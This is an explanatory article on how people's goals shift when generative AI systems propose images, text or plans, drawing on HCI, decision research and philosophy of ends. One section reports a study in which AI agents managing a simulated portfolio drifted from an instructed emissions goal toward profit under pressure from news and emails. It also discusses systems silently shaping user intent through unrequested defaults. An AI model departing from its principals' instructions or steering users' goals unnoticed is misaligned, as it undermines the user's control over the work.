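# How people's goals change when AI systems propose solutions

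## What a user's goal is, and what a proposed solution can change

Goal change in human-AI interaction is a shift in what a person wants from a piece of work while an AI system is helping with it. It arises especially with generative systems, which produce text, images, code or plans on request. A person asks for one thing, the system returns a proposal (any option it generates, such as a draft, an image or a plan), and the person then asks for something else. Researchers in human-computer interaction, design, decision-making and AI alignment study it under names such as evolving intent and target emergence. It matters in practice because a system that has to work out what its user wants may change what the user wants by showing proposals.

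*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for an image of a modern coffee shop. After looking at several results, the user realises that they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café instead. The images may have been good pictures of modern coffee shops, so the user isn't complaining about quality. The example illustrates the difference between changing a goal and rejecting a poor result, but it isn't evidence of how often goals change this way.

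### Outcomes, requirements and what goes unsaid

A goal is what a person wants a piece of work to achieve. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) represents a goal as $g = (o, R)$, where $o$ is the outcome the person wants and $R = \{r_1, \ldots, r_k\}$ is the set of requirements the outcome must meet. Each requirement is the smallest condition that someone can check on its own. For example, $o$ might be an image of a coffee shop, and $R$ might include "the interior looks modern" and "the picture fits a web banner".

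The café can be described as a new outcome or as the old outcome with new requirements, depending on how one words $o$, and the choice matters little. Fourati and colleagues avoid it by using the term "target", which they define as whatever determines, at least partially, what counts as success. By that definition the target has clearly changed, because a picture of worn armchairs and a chalkboard menu would have failed before and passes now.

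The stated goal is what the person tells the system they want, in this case a short phrase about a modern coffee shop. A latent goal is one the person already has but has not expressed, or cannot yet express. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from psychology, in which goals are mental representations of desired future states, and allows that some goals are unknown even to the person pursuing them. It cites Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), who found that people often left out objectives they later recognised as important. Kim and colleagues study only explicit goals, because those leave traces in a conversation. As a result, a requirement is recorded only when someone voices it, even if the user had wanted it all along.

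An unmentioned detail reflects a latent goal, in the strict sense, only if the user already has a preference about it. Suppose the user never mentioned the light in the coffee shop. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, distinguishes three cases. The light is underexpressed if the user has early morning in mind but did not say so, which makes it a latent goal. It is underconstrained if any light will do, and indeterminate if the user has no view yet but would form one by accepting or rejecting versions they are shown.

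In the coffee-shop example, the user may have liked warm, shabby places for years and lacked the words, or may have started to like them while using the system. The user would type "I realised I want" in either case. "Modern" may also have been just the first adjective that came to mind. Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment, so they treat a word typed on a whim the same as one typed after a week's thought.

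### From the purpose down to the details

Goals come in levels. Someone who requests an image usually has a reason for wanting it, and many smaller conditions for it to meet. Molinaro and colleagues connect the levels by asking why a person has a goal, which identifies the broader objective it serves, and how to achieve it, which identifies the steps. Kim and colleagues use three levels, in which a parent goal such as a full-day itinerary for Manhattan contains a child goal, the plan for the afternoon, which contains requirements such as a rest stop after lunch. The levels may not form a neat tree, since an activity can serve several purposes, each of which can be achieved in several ways.

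Suppose the user wants the image for a leaflet that will bring local people into a new shop. Changing the image from a modern coffee shop to a neighbourhood café then changes the goal for the image but not the goal for the leaflet. If the pictures instead led the user to try to attract passing office workers rather than local people, the leaflet's purpose would change too. A claim that "the user's goal changed" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level, such as the image or the leaflet.

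AI systems mostly have information about the lower levels of a user's goal. Molinaro and colleagues observe that these systems typically lack information about why a person is pursuing a task. Their example is a request to summarise a report. The right summary for a meeting differs from the right one for a new colleague, though the wording of the request may be identical. Influence also differs by level. In the chat logs that Kim and colleagues analysed, the models rarely shaped the overall outcome and contributed more to individual requirements.

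### What the next message changes

A user who has just seen a proposal can respond to the result, the procedure or the goal. The table gives the coffee-shop messages that Fourati and colleagues use to distinguish these responses, and their parallel example of a researcher building a program that recognises plant diseases.

| What the message changes | Coffee-shop image | Plant-disease classifier |
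|---|---|---|
| The result | Make it brighter and blur the background less | Report the predicted probability as well as the disease |
| The procedure | Make rough versions from several camera angles, then refine the best | Test versions with components removed, then compare with the best rival programs |
| The goal | Show a warm, quiet neighbourhood café | Stop chasing the benchmark score and build a more informative test |

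A user who asks for more brightness assumes they still want this picture, only better. Asking for a sketch first and refinement later changes the order of work but not the user's standard, whereas in the café example the standard changes.

The length of a conversation doesn't indicate which of these has happened. A user can spend forty messages refining one modern interior, but a single remark can be enough to replace it with something else.

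Fourati and colleagues describe round $t$ of an exchange using a goal $G_t$, a way of working $E_t$ and a current result $X_t$. The conventional model holds the goal fixed at $G_0$ and judges every result against it. Their model lets the goal depend on everything that has happened so far, $G_{t+1} = \Phi_G(\mathcal{H}_t)$, where $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the history of the interaction, including earlier images and the user's reactions to them. They place no restrictions on $\Phi_G$, which need not even be computable, so the equation allows for proposals to change goals but can't be used to predict when they will. They represent the user's evaluations with a separate term, $S_t$, because someone can be pleased with a picture but no longer want a picture of that kind.

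The levels are hard to separate in practice. Suppose the user asks for the image to be "more human", and the system adds a customer. When the user asks again, the system softens the lighting, and after a third request it changes the steel counter to wood. Each request looks like an edit to the result. Fourati and colleagues suggest that such a series may eventually reveal a different goal, even though the user never states it in any single message. The user may equally have wanted a homely place from the start and needed several attempts to get it across. One could show the user the first image again and ask whether it would have been acceptable at the time, but memory is unreliable here, and the transcript alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

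### What looks like a changed goal

Some new requests correct a misunderstanding without changing the user's goal. For example, a user might ask for a "coffee shop", see that the system has taken this to mean a shop selling bags of beans, and reply that there should be tables. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, which tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools) and distinguishes miscommunication from real change. Some of its faulty requests rest on a false premise. Its simulated users can also change their minds when the agent's question touches on a topic, and they do not fully state the change.

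The same team examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent platform and found some misalignment between request and intent in 23.7% of the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed. That figure covers misalignment in general, and the changes of mind in the benchmark follow rules that the researchers wrote, so neither measures how often users' goals change.

A user can also change a request because their belief about how to reach a goal has changed. Suppose the user wants the leaflet to look inviting and expects modern interiors to achieve this. The pictures show only glass and concrete, so the user, who still wants an inviting leaflet, learns that modern interiors do not serve that aim and asks for a café instead. Molinaro and colleagues argue that recording how goals relate to one another would help to separate desired outcomes from the methods a person is currently using. The hierarchy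 of goals complicates this, because a change of goal at one level is often a change of method at the level above. The two descriptions conflict only if we assume that a person's goal exists at a single level.

In *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study people who query a database in ordinary language. They list the user's commitments before and after a message as sets $S_{\text{pre}}$ and $S_{\text{post}}$, and count the user's intent as having drifted exactly when $S_{\text{pre}} \nsubseteq S_{\text{post}}$, meaning that at least one earlier commitment is gone. This test misses changes that only add commitments. In the image example, dropping "modern" from "modern coffee shop" would count as drift, but adding "in the evening" would not.

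The rule makes sense because an added requirement can only narrow the range of acceptable pictures, whereas a withdrawn one can let in pictures that the user would have refused. But a picture in someone's head doesn't spell out its conditions the way a database query does. The rule also can't be used to distinguish a user whose taste has changed from one who has only learned what "modern" looks like, since both drop that word.

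Goals also change for reasons unrelated to any proposal. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), changes in a person's life, personality and surroundings can alter their higher-level goals over months of use. A user who returns to the coffee-shop project in spring wanting a tea house may want it because they have moved to another town, rather than because of the images they saw earlier.

### Two meanings of "goal drift"

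The phrase "goal drift" can describe a person whose aims change while they work with an AI system. In much of the AI safety literature, it instead means an AI agent departing from a goal that a human gave it and has not changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Technical Report*. They had agents manage a simulated share portfolio with an instruction such as minimising the companies' carbon emissions, then used news stories and emails to push them towards profit instead.

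Their score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in suitable stocks when the agent is under pressure. An agent that puts 80% into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in the hardest setting. These models are from an earlier generation, so the numbers are of limited use for current ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) continues this work and concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goal.

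In the coffee-shop case, this kind of drift would mean that the system gradually moved towards bakeries while the user kept asking for a modern coffee shop. That is a fault by definition, because the instruction had not changed. If the user comes to prefer a café, no one has violated an instruction, and it is an open question whether anything has gone wrong.

Researchers also use related terms inconsistently. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, reserve "intent drift" for a system that keeps acting on wishes its user has withdrawn, for example by still including steel stools in the neighbourhood café. Liu and colleagues use it for the user's withdrawal itself. *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* (2026), a study of video-making, applies it to an AI system that reinterprets the creator's intent between stages of the work. *Boosting metacognition in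 entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes gradual changes in how users think and act, which they may not notice. Anyone comparing results across this literature has to check whether "drift" describes the user or the AI system.

### What generative systems add

Search engines and recommenders can also change what people want. Someone looking for photographs of modern coffee shops may come across a café and prefer it. But search engines retrieve existing material and recommenders rank items from a catalogue, while a generative system makes new candidates on request, as fast as the user can react to them. Fourati and colleagues note that producing candidates this quickly widens the range of alternatives and so can make a goal more explicit and more open to revision.

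People also bring a wider range of requests to current AI systems. Ram and colleagues describe earlier intent-inference systems as matching a user's actions against a bounded set of possibilities, such as a library of plans. Without such a set, a complete description of what the user wants may not exist for the system to recover.

An AI system also has to fill in details that the request left open. A picture of a coffee shop must show a particular floor, lighting and number of customers, even if the prompt mentions none of them. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls properties that an image model adds without any basis in the prompt "attribute hallucination". The prompt "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" a tall, white, tiered one. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) investigates how diffusion models, a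 common type of image generator, fill in details such as age, viewpoint or time of day when prompts deliberately omit them.

Text models do the same. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including giving travel advice, and checked whether models met each one when the prompt did not mention it. In 41.1% of cases, the models met the requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. The defaults also changed between two versions of GPT-4o released in 2024, with the tendency to produce skimmable text falling by 48%. So the details a user reacts to may depend on the version of the model.

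To the user, those details are part of the proposal. The user of the coffee-shop system did not ask for polished concrete or empty tables, but seeing them may have made a warm café appealing. Ram and colleagues point out that when a system silently fills in a default, it shapes the intent it then serves without appearing to take the initiative. How finished the images look may also matter. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) warns that users who see fully rendered results right away can settle on them before exploring other ideas. Some creators interviewed for the video-making study feared that common AI-generated patterns would pull their work "off course".

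Liking the new picture is not enough to show that the change to a café is good for the person. They may have chosen the café because it suits the leaflet, or only because it was the nearest alternative to a dull set of images. Fourati and colleagues hold that some influence is unavoidable whenever goals form through interaction, and they call it manipulation only when it undermines a person's ability to recognise, contest or redirect it. This distinction is hard to apply to a default that neither the user nor the designer noticed.

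To produce the next image, the system has to choose which goal to serve. It could keep to the modern coffee shop the user first asked for, switch to the café the user asks for now, or consider what would suit the leaflet that both requests were for. The user will then react to the new image as well.

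## Discovering, refining and replacing a goal

Which goal the system should pursue (the modern coffee shop, the café or the leaflet) depends partly on how the user came to want the café. If they wanted it from the start, the system only has to correct its estimate of what they want, but if the images gave them the idea, the system helped create that goal. Fourati and colleagues distinguish three kinds of goal change along these lines, and argue that some goals do not exist before the interaction.

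### Three kinds of change

Interaction reveals a goal when it makes explicit something the person already wanted. Fourati and colleagues give the example of a researcher who knows what their paper contributes but struggles to put it into words. Drafting and comparing formulations makes the contribution explicit, and the scientific aim doesn't change. Fourati and colleagues also count it as revelation when an AI system lacks the background to understand a request that a human colleague with the same background as the person would have understood at once.

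Interaction refines a goal when it makes a broad goal more specific without changing its direction. After several drafts, a researcher who wants to write a persuasive paper may decide that this means making it clear, empirically rigorous and accessible. They still want to persuade people of the same contribution.

Interaction replaces a goal when it changes the standard by which the person judges results. In the paper's example, a designer starts out wanting a minimalist look, explores some generated alternatives, and reorients the project towards accessibility. The designer might have chosen a sparse layout with pale grey text before, but would now reject it. Fourati and colleagues call this "constitution", a term that also covers forming a standard where there was none, as when a user who had no view about the light in the coffee shop forms one after seeing dawn and dusk versions.

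Both the researcher and the designer adopt accessibility as a new criterion, so the criterion alone doesn't show which kind of change has happened. The researcher still wants to persuade and treats accessibility as part of persuading, while the designer ranks it above the minimalism they began with. The paper defines refinement as preserving "substantial continuity" with the earlier standard but doesn't specify how much continuity is substantial, so there will be borderline cases.

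### Change and approval in the model

In the update rule $G_{t+1} = \Phi_G(\mathcal{H}_t)$, Fourati and colleagues use the history $\mathcal{H}_t$ to cover earlier images, the user's reactions to them, every earlier goal and way of working, what the person and the system did in each round, and influences that nobody observes, such as a lapse of attention. Two users with the same goal and the same image on the screen can therefore react differently to the next proposal, for instance because one has already turned down ten cafés.

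The meaning of $G_t$ is ambiguous. When interaction reveals a goal, the person wants the same thing before and after, yet the paper lists revelation among the cases where $G_{t+1} \neq G_t$. This is consistent only if $G_t$ is the description of the goal that the person and the system currently share. When interaction replaces a goal, $G_t$ must also reflect what the person wants. So a change in $G_t$ may mean that the person wants something different, or only that the shared description has become more accurate.

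The model separates how much a goal is changing from whether the person approves of it. The size of a change is $\Delta_t = D(G_t, G_{t+1})$, where $D$ measures how different two goals are. The average of the last $n$ changes is $(\Delta_{t-n+1} + \dots + \Delta_t)/n$, and a low average means the goal is stable. The person's endorsement of the goal, $S_t^G$, is a separate quantity, and so is their satisfaction with the result as a version of that goal, $S_t^{X|G,E}$. The model leaves $D$ abstract, so these formulas organise the possibilities but don't yet measure anything. The table applies the paper's four patterns to the coffee-shop user.

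| Pattern | Is the goal changing? | What the user thinks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Hardly | Approves of the goal, the result and the way of working | Asks for small edits to the café, then stops |
| Exploration | A lot | Varies | Tries a café, a tea house and a bakery |
| Stable dissatisfaction | Hardly | Disapproves of at least one of the three | Keeps asking for a café, but every image looks like a stock photo |
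| Branching | Turns in a new direction | May like the result but no longer want the goal | Has a good picture of a café and decides against cafés |

A system that assumes users endorse a goal once it stops changing will be wrong about some of them. Someone may stop asking for changes because they are tired or think this is the best they will get. Fourati and colleagues connect the second case with the economist Herbert Simon's account of bounded rationality, in which people stop searching once an option is good enough, and their standard for "good enough" rises or falls as they learn what is attainable. Even a user who sincerely approves of the final café may have lowered their standard to reach it.

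### The argument that some goals do not exist beforehand

Fourati and colleagues do not set out their argument in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. At the start of some tasks, what the person wants leaves certain comparisons between possible results unsettled.
2. The person settles some of these comparisons by looking at proposals.
3. How they settle them depends on which proposals they see, and what they wanted beforehand does not fix the answer.
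4. The comparisons they have settled are part of the standard by which they now judge results, and so part of their goal.
5. Therefore, in those tasks, part of the goal does not exist until the interaction has taken place.

A user can discover a trade-off they had never considered even when the system shows one image after another and they answer only yes or no.

Most people would accept that their wishes are incomplete at first and that looking at examples helps complete them. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which claims that prior wishes don't determine the outcome. Research on how people construct preferences supports this claim in general terms, but some of the paper's own illustrations don't.

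Fourati and colleagues describe a person who at first considers quality and cost equally important, then sees that the available options all cost about the same and gives more emphasis to quality. They interpret this as a change in the weights that make up the goal, but a person whose weights stayed fixed could behave the same way. Suppose the person ranks options by $U = w_q q + w_c c$, where $q$ is quality, $c$ is cheapness, and $w_q$ and $w_c$ are fixed weights. If $c$ is nearly the same for every option, the ranking follows $q$ whatever the weights are, so the person would seem to care more about quality even though their priorities hadn't changed. To show a real change, a researcher would have to offer them the original wide range of prices again and find that they now chose differently.

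Their example of a scientist is harder to explain away. The scientist begins with only a broad interest in an unfamiliar biological mechanism. An AI system suggests hypotheses and points out anomalies, and the scientist's question shifts from one mechanism to another. The second question could hardly have been part of what the scientist wanted before they knew about the anomaly. One could still say that the scientist wanted to understand whatever was going on, and that the new question serves this wish better.

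### Was the goal there all along?

That response to the scientist's case also supports a general objection that a goal that seems to emerge was already latent, and the interaction only uncovered it. Fourati and colleagues accept this for some revealed goals, but argue that the objection is weaker for refinement, where the goal existed only as a broad orientation, and for replacement, where the standard itself changes.

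This reply depends too much on the definitions. If "replacement" means that the standard changed, then by definition the person didn't hold the new standard before. The objector doubts that real people undergo replacement in this sense, and an invented example of a designer can't show whether they do.

A better test of the objection is to ask what the user would have settled on after seeing different proposals. Someone who believes in latent goals can say that the user was always disposed to prefer the café once they saw it. If almost any reasonable series of images would have led the user to the café, this description is fair, and there was a latent goal to discover. But suppose the user would have settled on a tea house if the system had shown one early. This is path dependence, in which people who start with the same goal end with different ones because they saw different proposals. The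 user then had several dispositions leading to different goals, and no single one was the latent goal. The objector could combine these dispositions into one conditional wish ("a café if I see these images, a tea house if I see those"), but that would describe how the user reacts to images rather than what they want.

The objection holds for revealed goals, because a revealed goal is by definition one the person already had.

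Refining a goal sometimes means discovering what it required all along. What makes a paper persuasive depends partly on its readers, so a researcher who wants to be persuasive and learns that their readers distrust papers without data has made this kind of discovery. But a short, blunt paper and a long, patient one might persuade the same readers equally well. If the researcher comes to want the blunt one, their earlier goals didn't determine that choice, unless they already had an unspoken taste for blunt papers.

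When a person replaces a goal, the objection fails for the goal they gave up but can still apply to the purpose behind it. The designer may always have wanted a site that people could use, and may have realised only later that the minimalist look made it harder to use. In that case, only their visual goal changed. The objection fails completely only if no purpose the person already had favours the new standard over the old one. Such cases probably exist, but they may be rarer than the paper's examples suggest, since most people who change a design can give a reason that would have made sense to them at the start.

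### Reasoning about ends

Philosophers have discussed the closely related problem of whether people can reason their way to a new goal (usually called an "end") or only to better means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* defines instrumentalism as the view that all reasons for action are means–end reasons. A strict instrumentalist would have to describe the move to the café either as a better way to get an inviting leaflet or as a change of taste that no reason supports.

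Aristotle seems to side with the instrumentalist when he writes that we deliberate about what is "toward" an end and not about ends themselves. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two meanings in this phrase. Something can be toward an end by being a means that causes it, as wearing a cloak keeps us warm. It can also be a constituent of the end, whose existence itself wholly or partly realises the end. The encyclopedia article illustrates a similar contrast with a salad, where buying the watercress is a means to making it and chopping the nuts is part of making it.

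The same contrast applies to the leaflet's picture. Switching to a better image generator is a means to an inviting picture. The picture's inviting quality consists in its warm light and worn armchairs, and a user who decides on them is working out what they wanted. Wiggins holds that, for Aristotle, finding and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem and a task for practical wisdom. He would presumably say that someone who works out the constituents of an end refines it, and that someone who gives it up for another replaces it. On this reading, Aristotle thinks that we wish for the good because we think it good, so replacing an end can also correct a mistake. Some scholars reject this reading because they think that, for Aristotle, nature sets our ends and individuals don't choose them.

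Aurel Kolnai's *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) opposed Aristotle more directly. A means usually affects other ends besides the one it serves, so choosing between means often involves deciding how much those other ends matter. A picture of a quiet café may attract neighbours and put off office workers, so a user who chooses it has also ranked neighbours above office workers. On this view, people replace a goal whenever they let one end give way to another, and doing so is an ordinary part of deliberation. A change counts as refinement only if it sacrifices no competing end.

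Henry Richardson comes closest to defining refinement. In the chapter *Ends in deliberation* (2012), he counts as an end anything central to deliberation about what to do, even if it only frames the problem, as the words "modern coffee shop" do at the start of a session. To specify an end is to replace it with a narrower version. In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he argues that this can be rational, depending on how well the specified end fits with the person's other ends. He extends this to ultimate ends, which nobody pursues for the sake of anything else.

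By this account, "a neighbourhood café in the evening" specifies "a neighbourhood café". But "a neighbourhood café" doesn't specify "a modern coffee shop", because a picture can fit the first description and not the second. Both descriptions specify "an inviting picture for the leaflet". The user can reason about which to prefer by asking which fits better with other things they want, such as not misleading people about what the shop looks like. So a change that Richardson would count as replacing the goal for the image can also be a revised specification of the goal for the leaflet.

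John Dewey would have resisted a sharp line between refining a goal and replacing it, because he saw both as outcomes of one process. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) he criticises the idea of fixed ends that come before our aims, and he preferred to speak of "ends-in-view", which people hold provisionally and revise as they go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She wonders whether she could jump it, then looks for a log to use as a bridge. The only log long enough is narrow at one end and she has poor balance, so she decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all. Investigating the means changed her end. If she had found a better log, she would have kept the same end and filled in its details.

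Dewey's account is also relevant to the claim that prior wishes don't fix the outcome. A man who usually cares more about a suit's durability and price than its style needs one for job interviews. Dewey argues that the man can't just add up his existing priorities, because he can't tell how much weight to give style until he sees it combined with the other qualities of actual suits and considers what the suit is for. His old weights may not fit the new situation, so he has to reset them as he deliberates.

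Anyone who believes in latent goals will say that the man wanted a job all along, and Dewey partly agrees. He accepts that judgement at some point "runs against the brute act of holding something dear as its limit", although the person may question that attachment later. If he is right, people can replace any one of their goals but not all of them at once, because something they still care about has to guide the change. This limits how much of a goal an interaction can create.

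### Could a good enough predictor skip the interaction?

If an AI system could predict that the user will end up wanting the café, it could produce that image immediately and skip the intermediate ones. Fourati and colleagues agree that better prediction reduces the need for interaction when the user has a stable goal and has merely expressed it badly. The harder case is a system that also predicts how the goal will develop. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) already propose treating AI alignment as a control problem over how people's preferences change, which requires some model of how they will change.

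Fourati and colleagues first reply that exact prediction may be impossible. In their example, the user has one of only two possible goals and switches to the other with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round, for reasons nobody can observe in advance. The chance of predicting the whole sequence of goals over $T$ rounds is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 100 rounds, this is about 0.6%.

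But the system needs to predict only the user's final goal. In this illustration that is nearly a coin toss too, because the user never stops switching, whereas the objection concerns goals that settle. Suppose instead that a user who wants a modern shop has a 10% chance in each round of switching to the café and never switches back. After 100 rounds, the probability that they want the café is above 99.99%, while the best guess at the exact sequence would have only a 10% chance of being right. The final goal can therefore be nearly certain even when the sequence leading to it is hard to predict. The paper's further objection that some goals never settle is stronger, because there is then no final result to deliver.

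Their main reply is that even a correct prediction is not enough. A user who is offered the café at once may reject it, because the system has removed the comparisons that would have led them to find it appealing and endorse it.

This is plausible up to a point. A user who has never seen the glass and concrete may not understand why the system is offering them a shabby café, but the system could provide a comparison by showing two modern interiors next to it. The paper contains no evidence that users need to see the full sequence of proposals, and the number they need should depend on the kind of change. A user whose latent goal was the café would probably recognise it at first sight, while one who would otherwise have replaced their goal needs to see whatever would have led them to replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) raises the possibility that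 nobody can adequately work out how to repair a stone wall without starting to repair it. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that users have to see every proposal before they know what they want.

It also matters how the steps toward a new goal influence the user. Some give the user reasons, for example by showing that modern interiors look cold on a leaflet. Others may only make an option familiar, so that the tenth warm interior appeals because the user has already seen nine. A short summary can convey the reasons but not the familiarity, which is not a reason to think the café a better goal.

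Fourati and colleagues also consider a system that presents the café with an explanation that convinces the user to accept it. They argue that the explanation raises new considerations or reorders the user's priorities, as the longer exchange would have. In their view, co-construction, their term for people and AI systems jointly shaping an outcome, has been "compressed into a single persuasive exchange".

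That answer saves the paper's thesis, that human participation can remain necessary however capable AI systems become, by weakening it. If listening to a one-minute explanation counts as participation, then people need only hear the case for a new goal and accept it. They don't have to explore, suggest anything or take the work in a direction of their own. The answer does show that a system can't bring someone to endorse a new goal without influencing them, but not that this requires an extended exchange.

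According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Dewey, he also thought that wanting to jump to the end of inquiry amounts to wanting to skip human life, because learning through living has value in itself. This is a good reason to want the interaction, but Fourati and colleagues can't use it because they intend their argument to hold even for people who don't value taking part.

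Path dependence is a bigger problem for the predictor than the arithmetic or the user's possible reluctance. Suppose the system predicts that one set of examples would lead the user to endorse the café, and that another, equally accurate set would lead them to endorse a tea house. Both predictions may be correct, but they give the system no reason to prefer one goal to the other, and it still has to choose which examples to show.

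## Why seeing a solution changes what people want

An example can remind someone of something they forgot to ask for, teach them what is possible, or push them towards a choice without teaching them anything. Psychologists, economists and design researchers studied these effects for decades before generative AI, mostly with lists, catalogues and sketches. Their explanations make different predictions about what a person will ask for next, so researchers can sometimes tell the causes apart.

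Suppose the user who needs a leaflet for the coffee shop is choosing between two designs and scores each out of 10. Design A gets 5 for quality and 9 for cheapness, and design B gets 8 and 5. If $w$ is the weight the user puts on quality, the totals are

$$U_A = 5w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 4w, \qquad U_B = 8w + 5(1-w) = 5 + 3w.$$

With equal weights ($w = 0.5$), A scores 7.0 and B scores 6.5. With $w = 0.7$, A scores 6.2 and B scores 7.1. The two tie at $w = 4/7$, or about 0.57, so a fairly small change of emphasis can reverse the ranking. But a user who switches from A to B after looking at more designs may not have changed $w$ at all.

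### Recognising what was left out

The user may have forgotten a criterion. Suppose the leaflet must also be readable from a few steps away, and A scores 2 on this while B scores 8. If all three criteria count equally, B now wins by 7.0 to 5.3, even though the relative importance of quality and cheapness hasn't changed.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how many of their own objectives people leave out when asked to list them. They asked business students to list their objectives for a decision they knew well, meaning everything they wanted the decision to achieve. The students then saw a master list of 28 to 31 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and matched these to their own entries. A ticked objective with no match was one the student had recognised as relevant but had not listed.

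| Decision | Participants analysed | Relevant objectives | Produced unaided | Recognised on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The last three columns are averages per person. In each study, people listed fewer than half of the objectives they later called relevant, and they missed important ones. In the first study, 71% of participants had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. The executive students ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written themselves, and their figures were 79% and 35%.

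The internship study is the most striking because its students were choosing an internship at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through, and still missed as many as the others did. On a nine-point scale, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had come up with.

Laziness doesn't explain this well, because the people who wrote the shortest lists should then have recognised the most objectives afterwards, and in the first study they did not. A more serious worry is that people will agree with almost anything on a list. Bond and colleagues added a bogus objective to the internship ratings, "allows me to mentor other employees", and it scored only 2.9. That is a fairly weak check, since they chose an objective they expected nobody to care about. The design also can't distinguish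 concerns students already had from ones they adopted on reading the list, so some of the recognised objectives may not have been latent goals.

Keeney had seen a similar pattern in business. In the 1990s he interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software, which its parent company had built from about a dozen acquisitions. The executives named 14 specific objectives each on average, and their combined list had 39. They agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the student data, because the executives may have been accepting colleagues' aims for the company rather than recognizing aims of their own that they had forgotten.

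All these people saw objectives written out in words, but the user of an image generator sees pictures. A picture of a café with a step at the door might remind the user about customers in wheelchairs, but only if they notice the step. Examples may not be the best reminder, either. A follow-up paper, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), compared several aids. People listed more objectives, without a drop in quality, when they were given the names of categories to think about, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. The other aids, which included sample objectives, helped less. Bond and colleagues think people miss objectives because they don't think broadly enough about the range of objectives, or deeply enough within the range they have considered.

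If this is why a user's request changed, their next message should add a requirement and keep the others. The user should also be able to say why the new requirement would have mattered at the start. And they should have given the same requirement in answer to a plain question, such as "who will be reading this, and where?", without seeing any picture.

### Learning what is attainable

In Herbert Simon's account of bounded rationality, people's standard for "good enough" depends on what they find attainable, so seeing an example can change it. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes someone selling a house who sets a minimum price each day and takes the best offer above it. Simon calls such a standard an aspiration level, and suggests that because it rises and falls, some option will usually satisfy the person.

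The leaflet user could also move from A to B this way, without ever weighing quality against cheapness. At first they accept any design that scores at least 5 for both, which includes A and B. After seeing several designs that score 8 for quality, they require at least 7 for quality, which rules out A.

On Simon's account, people ask for more of whatever has come easily and stop asking for what never appears. A user whose image generator always produces attractive shop interiors may become fussier about them. If it keeps garbling the shop's name, the user may decide that the picture doesn't need a sign. It seems sensible to raise one's standards after finding that better work is available. Dropping the sign is harder to judge, because another tool might have produced the lettering without trouble.

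Examples also show people which of their wishes conflict. People who say they want a large, cheap flat near the centre learn a lot from seeing what large, central flats cost. Pearl Pu, Boi Faltings and Paolo Viappiani built search tools around this idea, using a method called example-critiquing. The user states a few preferences, the system shows some options, and the user criticises them, for example as "too far from the university". The system then adds these criticisms to its model of what the user wants.

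The options that best match a user's stated preferences rarely bring out preferences the user hasn't mentioned. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2006), Viappiani, Faltings and Pu therefore also show options that would probably become the best if the user had one more preference. For someone who has mentioned only rent and size, the system might include a slightly more expensive flat with a balcony. A user who cares about balconies will then probably say so. In tests with real users, such suggestions led people to state more preferences and raised their chance of finding the item they liked most by up to 78%.

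That figure depends on how the item someone likes most is defined. The researchers defined it as the one a person chose after going through the whole collection, which is a reasonable benchmark if looking at flats reveals preferences. If looking at flats also changes preferences, that choice partly reflects the change, and part of the improvement may have arisen because the suggestions and the full list changed people's preferences in the same way.

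A user who has learned about a trade-off should give something up in the next message. They might accept a smaller leaflet to get better paper, and they should be able to say what they are giving up. A user who has remembered a forgotten objective has no reason to give anything up until the new requirement conflicts with an old one.

### When the problem changes with the solution

So far the user has learned more about a problem that stayed the same. Design researchers argue that in design the problem itself changes. In *Modeling Design Exploration as Co-Evolution* (1996), Mary Lou Maher and Josiah Poon represent a design project as a problem space $P$, which holds the requirements, and a solution space $S$, which holds the candidate designs. Both change over time. The requirements at time $t$ guide the search for solutions, so $P(t)$ shapes $S(t)$. The solutions then lead to new requirements,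 so $S(t)$ shapes $P(t+1)$.

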